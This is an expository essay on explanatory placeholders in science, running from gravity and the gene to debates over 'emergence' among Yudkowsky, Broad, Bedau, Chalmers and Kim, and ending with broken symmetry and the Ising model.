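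Newton had further evidence that gravity weakens with exactly the square of the distance. He noted that the point where each planet is farthest from the Sun stays in the same place. If the exponent were 2.01 instead of 2, that point would move around the Sun by about 1.8 degrees on every orbit, and astronomers would have noticed.

It also predicted future events. In 1758 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so on 13 March. In 1798 Cavendish tested attraction by hanging a rod from a wire, with a small lead ball at each end of the rod, and moving large lead balls close to the small ones. The rod turned towards the large balls by a measurable amount.

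Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. Mass and energy cause this curvature, and a falling body follows the straightest path available. This explains why a hammer and a feather fall together in a vacuum, which Newton had to accept as a measured fact. It also resolves Leibniz's worry about gravity acting across empty space, because a change in the Sun's gravity would reach us by travelling through the space in between at the speed of light.

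The equations of general relativity give the amount of curvature that goes with a given amount of matter, but they don't explain how mass curves space and time. Physicists still have to measure the constant that connects the two amounts. The theory also doesn't describe parts and what they do, as a chemist's account of muscle does. If a mechanism requires such parts, physicists still don't have one for gravity, more than three centuries after Newton.

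### A word free of hypotheses

The gene did gain a mechanism. *Developmental genetics with model organisms* notes that the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word in 1909 for what Gregor Mendel, who founded genetics with his experiments on peas, had described as factors. Johannsen wanted a word free of any hypothesis, so he used "gene" to mean only that something in the egg and sperm helps to determine an organism's traits, without specifying what it was.

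A breeder could have predicted very little from the word "gene" alone. The predictions came from counting offspring, above all in the fruit flies that Thomas Hunt Morgan bred at Columbia University in New York. Morgan found that genes on the same chromosome, one of the threadlike bodies in a cell's nucleus, sometimes separate, although they should pass to the offspring together. In *The Mechanism of Crossing-Over*, Muller (1916) reports that white eyes and stunted "rudimentary" wings separated in about 42 per cent of the offspring, while white eyes and a yellow body separated in only about 1 per cent. Morgan suggested that paired chromosomes swap sections when an egg forms. Two genes far apart would separate more often, because there are more places between them where a swap can happen.

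Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, realized in 1911 that these percentages could serve as distances. A textbook from Macmillan quotes his recollection that he went home and spent most of the night drawing the first chromosome map, neglecting his homework.

### Sturtevant's map

Sturtevant's *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (1913) mapped six genes on the X chromosome, one of the chromosomes that determine sex. Two of them affected eye colour and never separated, so he put them at the same place on the map. Two genes one unit apart on the map separate 1 per cent of the time.

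He built the map from short distances where he could. Yellow body and white eyes separated in 1.0 per cent of flies, white and vermilion eyes in 29.7 per cent, vermilion eyes and miniature wings in 3.0 per cent, and vermilion eyes and rudimentary wings in 26.9 per cent. With yellow at 0, this puts white at 1.0, vermilion at 30.7, miniature at 33.7 and rudimentary at 57.6. If the genes lie in a line, subtracting one position from another should give the other percentages.

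| Pair of genes | Distance on the map | Measured separation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and vermilion | 30.7 | 32.2 |
| White and miniature | 32.7 | 33.7 |
| Yellow and miniature | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| White and rudimentary | 56.6 | 45.2 |
| Yellow and rudimentary | 57.6 | 37.6 |

The first three predictions are within two percentage points. The last two are much too high. Sturtevant explained that if the chromosomes swap once between white and vermilion and again between vermilion and rudimentary, white and rudimentary end up together again. If the two swaps were independent, both would happen in 0.297 × 0.269, or about 8 per cent of cases. Each double swap adds to both of the shorter distances but not to the measured distance between the outer pair, so the prediction drops from 56.6 to about 40.6 per cent. The measured 45.2 implies that double swaps happened in only 5.7 per cent of cases, so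 one swap seems to make another nearby less likely.

This doesn't explain the 37.6, because a slightly shorter stretch of the same chromosome gave 45.2. The 37.6 was probably a bad measurement, since Muller later put the separation between genes at opposite ends of the chromosome at about 45 per cent.

Muller also explained how the idea could have failed. Some geneticists imagined chromosomes as pods that opened towards each other and exchanged genes one at a time, like beans. The percentages would differ if some beans came loose more easily than others. But separating one gene from its neighbour would not affect the next gene along, so nobody could calculate the third percentage from the other two. In the flies, whole sections moved together.

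Geneticists were soon using the map to predict the results of new crosses. Morgan and Bridges (1916), in *Sex-linked Inheritance in Drosophila*, describe a gene called "facet" that roughens the surface of the eye. It separated from vermilion 40 per cent of the time. Yellow, at the end of the map, usually separated from vermilion only 34 per cent of the time, so they inferred that facet lay very near yellow. A second cross placed it at 2.2 on the map.

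They could even map a gene from missing flies. "Lethal *sc*" killed the males that inherited it, so they knew of it only because some females had half as many sons as daughters. They measured its distance from two genes with visible effects, at positions 43 and 57 on the map. One cross placed the lethal gene at 66.5 and the other at 65.3.

By then Muller and his colleagues had studied more than a hundred genes. These fell into four groups that separated independently, the same number as the fly's pairs of chromosomes. A century later, *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* compared early map positions on the X chromosome with the genes' positions in the DNA. Plotted against each other, the two sets of positions fell almost exactly on a straight line.

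### From a possible fiction to DNA

Geneticists could do all this work while doubting that genes existed. Morgan (1934) said in his lecture for the 1933 Nobel Prize, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine*, that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or fictitious. He added that "it does not make the slightest difference" to their experiments. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* calls this early gene an instrumental one, a tool for turning data into predictions.

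Morgan was right about the crosses, since a breeder would draw the same map whether genes were real or fictitious. But the answer affected what biologists tried next, because they could purify a gene only if it was a physical substance. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty extracted a substance from dangerous pneumonia bacteria. It gave harmless bacteria, and their descendants, the protective coat of the dangerous kind. Enzymes that digest protein did not stop it from working, but enzymes that break down DNA did. Many biologists still suspected that traces of protein were responsible, because DNA seemed too simple to carry so much information.

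James Watson and Francis Crick made DNA a much better candidate for the material of genes in 1953 by working out its structure. It has two chains joined by pairs of chemical units called bases, and each base pairs with only one other kind. The order of the bases on one chain fixes the order on the other, which suggests how a cell could copy a gene. Biologists later worked out how cells use this order to build proteins, so they could say what happens when one part changes. Changing one particular base from A to T in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit the change from both parents.

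Finding the mechanism also showed that the word "gene" covered several different things. Early geneticists had generally assumed that the same unit mutated, separated from its neighbours and affected a trait. In the 1950s the American biologist Seymour Benzer mapped a virus finely enough to show that the units doing these three things differ in size, and he gave each its own name. In 1977 biologists found that many genes contain stretches that the cell cuts out of its working copy. By joining the remaining pieces in different ways, a cell can make several proteins from one gene. Some genes overlap, and others make no protein at all. The number of genes in a stretch of DNA can therefore depend on whether a biologist counts inherited differences or products. Sturtevant's map still works, although the things he mapped are less uniform than he could have known.

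### Sketches and filler terms

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver call an incomplete account of this sort a "mechanism sketch". It describes some of the stages and leaves black boxes where nobody yet knows the parts or what they do. Genetics had such a sketch in the 1940s, when experiments on bread mould suggested that each gene controls the production of one enzyme. The word "controls" stood in for the unknown steps between the gene and the enzyme.

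Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) calls such words "filler terms". His examples include "encode", "process" and "represent", which suggest a kind of activity without explaining how it happens. He thought they slow progress when people forget that they are provisional, because people then mistake a sketch of a mechanism for a finished explanation.

A filler term can guide research if it describes what would fill the gap. In 1955 Crick could not see how amino acids, the components of proteins, would fit directly onto the bases that determine their order. He proposed that a special enzyme joins each amino acid to a small "adaptor" that can bind to specific bases. He didn't know what the adaptor was. Biochemists in Boston soon found small RNA molecules that served as adaptors. They had not read his proposal, so it didn't guide their search, but he had described the adaptor well enough for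 people to recognize that these molecules fit the description.

Someone who writes "the brain encodes the memory" might know which connections between nerve cells change, or might know only that the animal remembers. One way to check is to replace "encodes" with "somehow produces". If the sentence still tells the reader just as much, the verb was only a placeholder for an explanation. In Crick's case, the replacement would remove the adaptor, its size and the enzyme.

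Gravity and the gene were useful placeholders mainly because people could calculate one measurement from others and test the calculations by moving lead balls or choosing which flies to mate. They could do neither with entelechy. Newton and Johannsen also said openly what they didn't know, but this may matter less. Roger Cotes, who edited the 1713 *Principia*, argued in its preface that gravity was as basic a property of bodies as extension. He came close to declaring the question of its cause closed, but anyone who agreed with him could still calculate the path of a comet. Admitting ignorance matters more for finding the cause, because someone who thinks gravity is basic has no reason to look for one.

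### The planet that wasn't there

It is easy to find virtues in placeholders that succeeded. Caloric was quantitative too, and it failed. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier offers an even closer comparison, because he used the same method twice. Astronomers had known since the 1820s that Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 he calculated where to look. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

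In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where it comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round, mostly because the other planets pull on it. But it was moving 38 arcseconds a century more than he could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He proposed an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor then told him about seeing a dark spot cross the Sun that spring. Le Verrier calculated that the object orbited the Sun in just under 20 days, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan.

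Vulcan had everything that made gravity and the gene useful except a way to intervene, which Neptune had also lacked. But there were warning signs. Le Verrier himself estimated that the doctor's planet was far too light to account for Mercury's motion. Astronomers looked for Vulcan crossing the Sun in March 1877 and saw nothing. Two observers reported seeing it during an eclipse in 1878, but others could not confirm the sightings, and eclipse photographs from the early twentieth century showed no planet big enough.

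The American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law instead. In 1894 he showed that gravity would account for Mercury's motion if it weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016, but this exponent turned out to give the wrong motion for the Moon. In 1915 Einstein used general relativity, which had no number he could adjust, to calculate that Mercury's closest point to the Sun should move an extra 43 arcseconds a century, which agreed with the best measurements of the time.

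Numbers and tests make it possible to find out whether a placeholder names something real, but they don't guarantee that it does. Vulcan's supporters could learn that they were wrong because Le Verrier had said where the planet should be.

Nobody can yet judge the name "dark matter" with hindsight. Astronomers use it for unseen matter whose gravity would explain how fast galaxies rotate and how much they bend light. They estimate there is about five times as much of it as ordinary matter, and physicists have spent decades trying to detect its particles. A minority of researchers think the law of gravity needs changing instead, as it did to explain Mercury's orbit.

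## "Emergence" in the rationalist critique and in philosophy

Phlogiston and vital force are easy to criticise because everyone now knows that they failed, so *The Futility of Emergence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the same complaint about "emergence", a word that scientists still use. People usually call a large system's behaviour emergent when it arises from the interactions of many simpler parts. For example, an ant that finds food leaves a scent on its way home, other ants follow the scent and strengthen it, and the colony ends up with a trail that no ant planned.

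His argument has three premises:

1. On its usual definition, "emergent" describes everything in the universe larger than a quark.
2. People commonly offer "emergence" as an explanation without describing how the parts produce the result.
3. Offered that way, the word gives no new predictions and no model that anyone could reason with.

He concluded that "emergence", used like this, is a mysterious answer. He objected to the noun but accepted saying that one thing "emerges from" another if a specific model follows. For example, chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, and physicists have equations for those interactions that others can test.

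Quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons. A market crash isn't a quark, so the definition covers it, but nobody would feel they understood a crash better if told "It's not a quark!" One reader suggested that a large triangle tiled from small triangles isn't emergent, and was told that an enthusiast would say the large shape emerges from the small ones. Still, the first premise depends on the definition, which Yudkowsky took from Wikipedia, and most of the word's defenders have offered a narrower one.

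The second premise is about how people talk, and Yudkowsky gave little evidence for it. He wrote that he had lost track of how often he had heard people say "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!", but he named none of them. Several readers said they had only ever used the word as a description. In 2025 another reader searched online for "the power of emergence" and found, on the first page of results, an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on the subject, called emergence "something magical that happens in certain systems". Johnson went on to describe how ants manage without a map or a leader, so he was probably speaking figuratively. The search shows that some respectable writers use the word loosely, but not that this use is common or that it stopped anyone from asking questions.

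### Deleting the word

Yudkowsky proposed two exercises for the third premise. The first is to delete "emergent" from a sentence and see whether the sentence loses anything. The second is to replace the word with "magical".

"Memory is an emergent property of the brain" tells us no more about what people will remember or forget than "Memory is a property of the brain" or "Memory is a magical property of the brain". All three sentences are consistent with people remembering a list of words better after a night's sleep, and also with people remembering it worse.

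In the sentence "The diagonal path across the lawn is an emergent feature of the campus", the word "emergent" implies that no architect drew the path and that students wore it into the grass by walking to class. Anyone could check this against the architect's plans. Deleting "emergent" or replacing it with "magical" would lose this implication. "Unplanned" would convey it better, because "emergent" can also suggest that the result was hard to foresee, and a path along the shortest route to class is easy to foresee.

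The second exercise is less fair than the first. One defender of the word "emergent" pointed out that it suggests something that follows from the parts in a way we haven't yet worked out, whereas "magic" suggests something nobody can ever know. Calling memory emergent or magical yields no predictions about it. But believing that memory is emergent rather than magical gives a neuroscientist a reason to study neurons and their connections.

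### What the word might rule out

Yudkowsky challenged his readers to name something that isn't emergent. The most popular answer was anything that a designer or a central controller arranged. Prices in a free market come from many separate transactions, whereas in a planned economy an office sets them. People once thought that the queen directed a bee colony. Calling the colony's behaviour emergent denies this, and implies that foragers should keep working after a beekeeper removes the queen.

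A related answer is that calling something "emergent" rules out a single local cause. One reader gave the example of a driver stuck in a motorway jam. If ten cars have crashed a mile ahead, the crash explains the jam. If nothing has happened ahead, the explanation has to lie in how all the drivers behave. In 2008 Japanese researchers reported such a case after asking 22 people to drive at a steady speed round a circular track with no obstacles. Small differences in speed grew until some of the cars had to stop. A driver who slows slightly makes the next driver brake a little harder, and so on back along the line. This account gives the steps that produce the jam, and it predicts that the jam will dissolve if drivers leave longer gaps and brake more gently. Calling the jam "emergent" gives us only a reason to look for an account of this kind.

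Other readers used "emergence" for results that they knew must follow from the parts, though they couldn't describe how. Their example was Langton's ant, a simple computer program in which an "ant" moves over a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, and changes the colour of each square as it leaves. For roughly 10,000 steps it leaves an irregular pattern. Then it begins repeating a 104-step cycle that moves it steadily along a diagonal. Anyone can check this by running the program, but nobody has a simple argument that derives the diagonal path from the rules.

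Used this way, "emergent" openly marks a missing explanation. But it describes what people know, so if a mathematician found the missing argument, the road would no longer be emergent, even though nothing about the ant had changed. Yudkowsky raised this point when he asked his readers whether they meant a property of the thing or of their own perspective on it.

The sharpest disagreement was about superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some materials at low enough temperatures. A reader called it a perfect example of emergence, along with the magnetism of iron. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too, and that this was the problem. Another reader objected that people don't usually count these as emergent. A piece of metal that doesn't superconduct consists of smaller pieces that don't either, so nothing new has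 appeared.

Yudkowsky and the reader may have meant different things by "non-superconductivity". If it means the ordinary conduction of a copper wire, then Yudkowsky had a point, because ordinary conduction also depends on many electrons moving among many atoms. If it means only the absence of superconductivity, then the reader was right that "emergence" excludes something. Neither reading helps a physicist predict which metals will lose their resistance, which requires a theory of how electrons pair up in the cold metal. The study of such collective changes is now a large part of physics.

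Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that so many people thought "emergence" a useful concept while defining it differently. Some replied that people also disagree about what "cause" and "intelligence" mean, and nobody proposes to give those words up. This is a fair defence of keeping the word, but a listener who hears it without a definition still has to guess which of several claims the speaker is making.

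### A new definition in 2025

The argument started again in 2025, when a blogger posted a stricter definition on LessWrong. Under this definition, a system is emergent only if it is more complex than the sum of its parts and resembles some large-scale pattern more closely than it resembles its components. An eye, for example, resembles a camera more than it resembles its cells. Eyes have evolved independently many times from different cells, so "eye" names something that isn't in a list of those cells. The noise and heat of traffic are not emergent under this definition, because they add disorder rather than structure. The blogger's main proposal was a cycle in which pressure disturbs a stable system, which then settles into a new arrangement that becomes the basis for the next.

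A critic asked what "complex" meant. The blogger replaced it with "intricately ordered", which raises much the same question. Another critic complained more generally that people often answer an attack on an idea by inventing a different idea and giving it the same name. Even if the new idea is good, the criticism of the old one still applies. The blogger replied that Yudkowsky had dismissed the whole word because some people use it badly, when he could have suggested a better definition.

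Both were partly right. A careful definition published in 2025 can't change what someone meant in 2007 by saying that intelligence just emerges. But Yudkowsky called emergence futile in his title, without qualification, and did not discuss any philosopher's definition, although philosophers had been arguing about the term since the 1920s. One participant said that people could have avoided much of the trouble by distinguishing weak emergence from strong emergence.

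### Broad's archangel

The older tradition is British emergentism. The critic George Henry Lewes gave the word "emergent" its technical sense in 1875, and the philosopher Samuel Alexander and the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan built theories on it in the early 1920s. *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (Broad, 1925), by the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, gives the clearest version.

Broad thought Driesch's entelechy a poor explanation, but he didn't think that rejecting it obliged anyone to accept mechanism, so he looked for a third position. Part of his objection was that entelechies can't be moved and observed as groups of atoms can. A chemist can move such a group from one compound to another and see how both change, but nobody can move an entelechy from a living man into a corpse and watch the man stop behaving like a living thing and the corpse start.

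He argued that to predict what a whole will do, we always need to know both how its parts behave separately and a rule for combining them. Suppose one tap delivers 5 litres a minute and another delivers 3. It doesn't follow that the two together deliver 8, since they may share a pipe. We expect the sum only because of our experience with other taps.

Physicists have a combining rule for motion that works for everything they have tried. Someone who knows the general laws of mechanics can therefore predict how a clock will behave from a description of its springs and wheels, even if they have never seen one. Broad called a theory of this kind mechanistic. He called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the most complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone and in other wholes.

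Broad's best candidate for emergence was chemistry. Silver and chlorine always make silver chloride when they combine in the right way, so the parts completely determine the result. But as far as anyone knew in 1925, a chemist who had studied silver, chlorine and all their other compounds could not work out the properties of silver chloride without examining a sample. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could see atoms as easily as we see haystacks and had no trouble with calculation. If chemical properties are emergent, even the archangel could not predict those of silver chloride without a sample.

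This claim rules out a great deal. It would be false if anyone deduced the properties of a compound from general laws about its parts, and within two years physicists had begun to do so. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate the energy of two hydrogen atoms at different distances. The energy was lowest when the atoms were close together, so they should form a molecule. The same reasoning showed why two helium atoms should not. The calculation used only the ordinary electric forces between the particles and the general rule Broad had said chemists lacked, a combining rule for electrons that already worked for single atoms.

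Their method gives only about two-thirds of the measured strength of the bond in a hydrogen molecule, but by the 1960s the best calculation differed from the best measurement by about one part in ten thousand. The spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg then measured the bond again and found that the calculation had been right. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin has argued that successes like this did more to end British emergentism than any philosophical objection.

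Hydrogen is the simplest molecule, and for large molecules chemists still rely on approximations and on what they know of the molecule's shape. Some philosophers conclude that physicists have not fully derived chemistry from physics. Broad would not have taken the difficulty of the mathematics as support for his view, because his archangel could do any calculation. He had also been careful, writing "so far as we know" throughout and accepting as very probable that all atoms consist of the same charged particles in different arrangements.

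One of Broad's examples survived. He imagined an archangel who knew the structure of ammonia and could predict from it that ammonia dissolves easily in water and what it does to the nerves in a human nose. Broad thought the archangel still couldn't know what ammonia smells like, or that it smells of anything, without sniffing it or asking someone who had. He concluded that separate basic laws must connect what happens in the body with what people experience.

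### Gliders in the Game of Life

In *Weak Emergence*, the American philosopher Bedau (1997) defined a more modest idea of emergence. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step. There is no short cut, so even a perfect calculator would have to go through the steps, though much faster than we could.

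His main example was the Game of Life, devised by the British mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. Only two rules apply at every step. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise dies.

One famous pattern, the glider, has five living cells. The table gives the column and row of each of its living cells over four steps, with rows numbered from the top.

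| Step | Living cells (column, row) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2,1) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) (3,3) |
| 1 | (1,2) (3,2) (2,3) (3,3) (2,4) |
| 2 | (3,2) (1,3) (3,3) (2,4) (3,4) |
| 3 | (2,2) (3,3) (4,3) (2,4) (3,4) |
| 4 | (3,2) (4,3) (2,4) (3,4) (4,4) |

At the start, the cell at (2,1) has only one living neighbour, at (3,2), so it dies. The dead cell at (1,2) has three, at (2,1), (1,3) and (2,3), so it comes alive. After four steps every number in the list is one higher than at the start, so the glider has its original shape again, one cell further down and one further to the right. No cell moves, and none of the rules is about movement.

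The path of a lone glider isn't weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, even though people often offer the glider as a model case of emergence. Bedau agreed that a lone glider needs no simulation. Once we know that it shifts one cell diagonally every four steps, we can calculate that after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells down and 1,000 to the right.

We do need a simulation to find out whether a random scatter of living cells will soon produce a glider. Bedau showed two such scatters. In one, a glider was forming by step 26, and in the other there was still none at step 115. He knew no way to tell them apart except by letting them run. People also had to run the R pentomino, another pattern of five cells, to learn whether it grows for ever. It throws off gliders and debris in all directions, but settles down after 1,103 steps.

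Conway showed that gliders in Life can carry signals between patterns that work as logic gates, so a large enough pattern can carry out any computation. Alan Turing had proved that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no single procedure can decide, for every pattern in Life, whether it will eventually settle down. This doesn't show that a particular pattern has no short cut, and Bedau admitted that he had no proof for the R pentomino, only the evidence that nobody had found a short cut.

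One of the definition's two other problems is that a simulation can be more or less direct. In 1984 the programmer Bill Gosper published a method that stores the future of small squares of the grid and reuses it whenever those squares recur, so it can skip huge numbers of steps in regular patterns. One proposal is therefore to treat weak emergence as a matter of degree, depending on how much simulation a result needs.

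The definition is also too broad. Someone could make up a property such as "has a prime number of living cells at step 500", and for many patterns only simulation would show whether they have it. Bedau accepted this, saying that weak emergence is the rule, not the exception. He allowed that even a knife's ability to slice bread might count. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds a second condition, that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full list can capture them. A million alternating zeros and ones are compressible because a short phrase describes them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly aren't. This condition would exclude mere disorder that is hard to predict.

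In Bedau's longest example, the word "emergence" adds little to the explanation. He and his colleagues studied a computer model of evolution in which simple agents search for food and pass on their search strategies with random changes. In one version the rate of change could evolve too. They reasoned that a population needs a high rate when it has much to learn and a low one when it has good strategies to keep. If so, the rate should rise when all the agents suddenly forget what their ancestors had learned. At step 333,333 they scrambled every agent's strategy. The rate rose sharply, then fell again as the population recovered. Bedau called the result weakly emergent because they needed a simulation to test the idea, but the prediction came from the hypothesis about learning and forgetting.

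### Strong emergence and consciousness

A property is strongly emergent, as in Broad's theory, if it could not be deduced even from complete knowledge of the parts and their laws. The philosopher David Chalmers warned in *Varieties of Emergence* that people keep confusing strong emergence with weak emergence. He was writing for a workshop where about half the papers concerned each kind, so the speakers risked talking past one another. Chalmers also defines weak emergence more loosely than Bedau does. In a passage that Closer To Truth quotes, he requires only that facts about the phenomenon be unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level.

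Chalmers says in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006) that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. His reason resembles Broad's point about ammonia. A colour-blind scientist might know every physical fact about the brain and still be unable to deduce what it is like to see red. If so, Chalmers argues, there must be basic laws beyond those of physics that connect physical states with experiences.

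Many philosophers accept the story about the scientist but reject the conclusion. On one view, she lacks an ability, such as imagining or recognizing red, rather than a fact. On another, she lacks only a way of thinking about a brain state that she already knows under a different description. These replies would explain, without adding any new laws, why the deduction seems impossible to us. Nobody has settled the matter, but both sides agree that refuting Chalmers would take a derivation of experience from physics.

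Bedau's main target was a version of strong emergence in which the new property also acts on the parts, in ways the parts' own powers don't account for. He called this "uncomfortably like magic", which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint. He also noted that defenders kept citing the same two authors, the chemist Michael Polanyi on embryos and the neuroscientist Roger Sperry on consciousness, whose papers were by then about 25 years old. Bedau took this as a sign that the idea had not led to an active research programme.

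### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument against properties of this kind. Suppose that a toothache makes Maria pick up the telephone to call a dentist. Kim's argument, applied to this case, has four premises:

1. The ache depends on a state of Maria's brain but is not the same thing as that state.
2. The ache causes her hand to move.
3. Any physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is enough to produce it.
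4. If one cause is enough to produce an event, nothing separate also causes it, unless the event has two complete causes, as when two gunmen hit the same victim at once.

The movement of Maria's hand is a physical event, so by the third premise it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the state of her brain. The ache is separate from that state, by the first premise. The fourth premise then implies that the ache causes nothing, unless hand movements regularly have two complete causes, as the death of the gunmen's victim did. Hardly anyone believes they do. So if the other premises are true, the second must be false.

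The same argument applies even if the ache causes only other mental states, such as worry, because the worry also depends on a state of the brain. To cause the worry, the ache would have to cause that brain state, which is another physical event.

A defender of weak emergence can reply by rejecting the first premise. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, describes how weakly emergent things influence their parts, using patterns like those in Life. In Life, a pattern called an eater destroys any glider that runs into it. It is true that the eater destroyed the glider, but the eater is nothing over and above its cells, so its action and theirs are not two competing causes of one result.

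This reply works for gliders and tornadoes, and Kim would not have objected to it, since he was attacking properties that are something more than their parts. It works for the toothache only if the ache is nothing more than activity in Maria's brain. Believers in strong emergence deny this, so they need to reject another premise, and which one they reject affects what their theory predicts.

Broad's theory would conflict with the third premise. He thought that chemical compounds might behave in a living body in ways that no study of them elsewhere would reveal. An experimenter could in principle test this by checking whether molecules in a nerve cell ever do something the laws of physics don't allow. Nobody has found such a case. Giving up the second premise instead avoids any conflict with physics, but then the ache makes no difference to what Maria does, including what she says about her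 tooth, so no measurement of her behaviour could support this view.

### Which sense the criticism hits

Yudkowsky's criticism applies best to people who don't say which sense they mean. Someone who says only that memory is emergent might mean that nobody designed it, that a simulation of the brain would produce it, or that even a perfect simulation would not let us deduce it. The last two contradict each other. A listener who agrees has therefore not agreed to anything in particular, and the speaker can switch meanings if someone objects. Asking "could an archangel work it out?" is a quick way to find out which one they meant.

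Calling something weakly emergent is not an empty claim, because it rules out a short cut and would be refuted if someone found one. But it is seldom a full explanation. The fates of the R pentomino and of a random scatter are both weakly emergent, yet they turn out quite differently, and only the rules and the starting pattern explain why. Someone who asks how the brain produces memory and is told that memory is weakly emergent learns only that they will probably need a computer to work out the answer. Bedau made the same point about consciousness, writing that even if we had good evidence that it is weakly emergent, the puzzles about consciousness itself would remain.

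"Emergence" also has more specific uses. Language model researchers, for example, call an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and large ones have it, and whether that claim is correct depends on their measurements.

If strong emergence is a mistake, it is mostly a different kind of mistake. Broad's claim about chemistry was definite enough for physicists to refute, as Joule refuted caloric. The claim about consciousness is harder to test, and the version in which consciousness has no effects is nearly as hard to refute by experiment as Kelvin's directing will. Even so, the claim implies that a certain kind of deduction will never succeed.

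Even a definite claim about emergence can lead someone to stop investigating too early. Alexander recommended accepting emergent qualities with "natural piety", a phrase that Broad called "philosophic jam" for swallowing facts whole. Broad thought that chemists had made steady progress without assuming that a mechanistic explanation was possible, and that physiologists could do the same. But he also saw a practical advantage in looking for mechanisms anyway, because even a search that fails to find an explanation will probably teach us a great deal about details we would not otherwise have looked for.

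## Emergence as a research programme in physics and complexity science

Broad asked what an archangel with unlimited powers of calculation could deduce. Physicists who study emergence usually assume that the archangel could deduce everything about a magnet or a crystal, and ask how people without its powers can understand such things. The American physicist Philip Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including brains. But he argued that someone who can reduce everything to simple laws can't necessarily reconstruct the universe from those laws.

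One of Anderson's examples was superconductivity. By his count, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did. He attributed the delay to the fact that large collections of particles often settle into states that no one would expect from the symmetry of the laws, though the delay by itself might only show that the mathematics was hard.

### Broken symmetry

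Ammonia puzzled Anderson when he was a student. Chemists told him that the molecule is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom on one side of a triangle of three hydrogens, so that one end has a negative charge and the other a positive one. His physics professor was teaching him that nothing can have such lopsided charge in a state that doesn't change, because the laws are the same for both sides of the triangle.

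Both were right. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the triangle, and it does so about 30 billion times a second, so over any ordinary period it spends equal time on each side. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it turns inside out a tenth as often. Nobody had observed the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride doing this at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a plant has about 40 atoms and a twist in one direction, and it never changes into its mirror image.

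The laws are still the same for the sugar and its mirror image, but the molecule is stuck in one of the two forms. Physicists call this broken symmetry, which means that a system's state is less symmetrical than the laws it obeys. A crystal is another example, because the laws are the same at every point in space but the atoms sit only at regularly spaced points. Someone who reasoned from the symmetry of the laws alone would get small molecules right and large ones wrong, even though the same laws apply to both.

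### A model magnet

The Ising model, named after the German physicist Ernst Ising, shows how a large system can break a symmetry. Imagine a square grid with a "spin" at each point that points either up or down. Two neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, and heat makes spins flip at random. If *m* is the number of a spin's neighbours that point up minus the number that point down, the chance that the spin points up is

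1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2m/T)),

where *T* is the temperature, measured in units of the strength of the force between neighbours. This rule doesn't favour up over down.

To describe the whole grid, physicists count each up spin as +1 and each down spin as −1 and take the average, which they call the magnetization. It is the model's order parameter, meaning it is zero when the system is disordered and nonzero when it is ordered. The table compares the rule for one spin with the magnetization of a very large grid whose spins have settled mostly pointing up.

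| Temperature | Chance that a spin points up if all four neighbours do | Magnetization |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9997 | 0.999 |
| 2.0 | 0.982 | 0.911 |
| 2.2 | 0.974 | 0.785 |
| 2.3 | 0.970 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0.935 | 0 |

Between 2.2 and 2.3, the chance for a single spin hardly changes, but the magnetization falls to zero at the critical temperature, about 2.269. The chemist Lars Onsager found the exact value in 1944. Before that, according to McKenzie (2025) in *Emergence*, many scientists doubted that forces between neighbours alone could line up distant spins.

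The result also depends on how the spins are arranged. Ising showed in 1925 that spins in a single line do not magnetize at any temperature above absolute zero, and he wrongly concluded that the same was true in three dimensions. In a line, reversing every spin beyond some point creates only one mismatched pair, so heat can easily cause this. In a grid, a reversed patch has mismatched pairs all along its edge, so a larger patch takes more energy to reverse. The model therefore does well on the second test for a suspect word, since we can change the arrangement of the parts and work out what happens.

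### Why different materials share the same numbers

Just below the critical temperature, the magnetization is proportional to a fixed power of the distance from that temperature. The exponent, called a critical exponent, is about 0.326 in the three-dimensional Ising model, so when the temperature gets ten times closer to the critical one, the magnetization shrinks by a factor of about 2.1.

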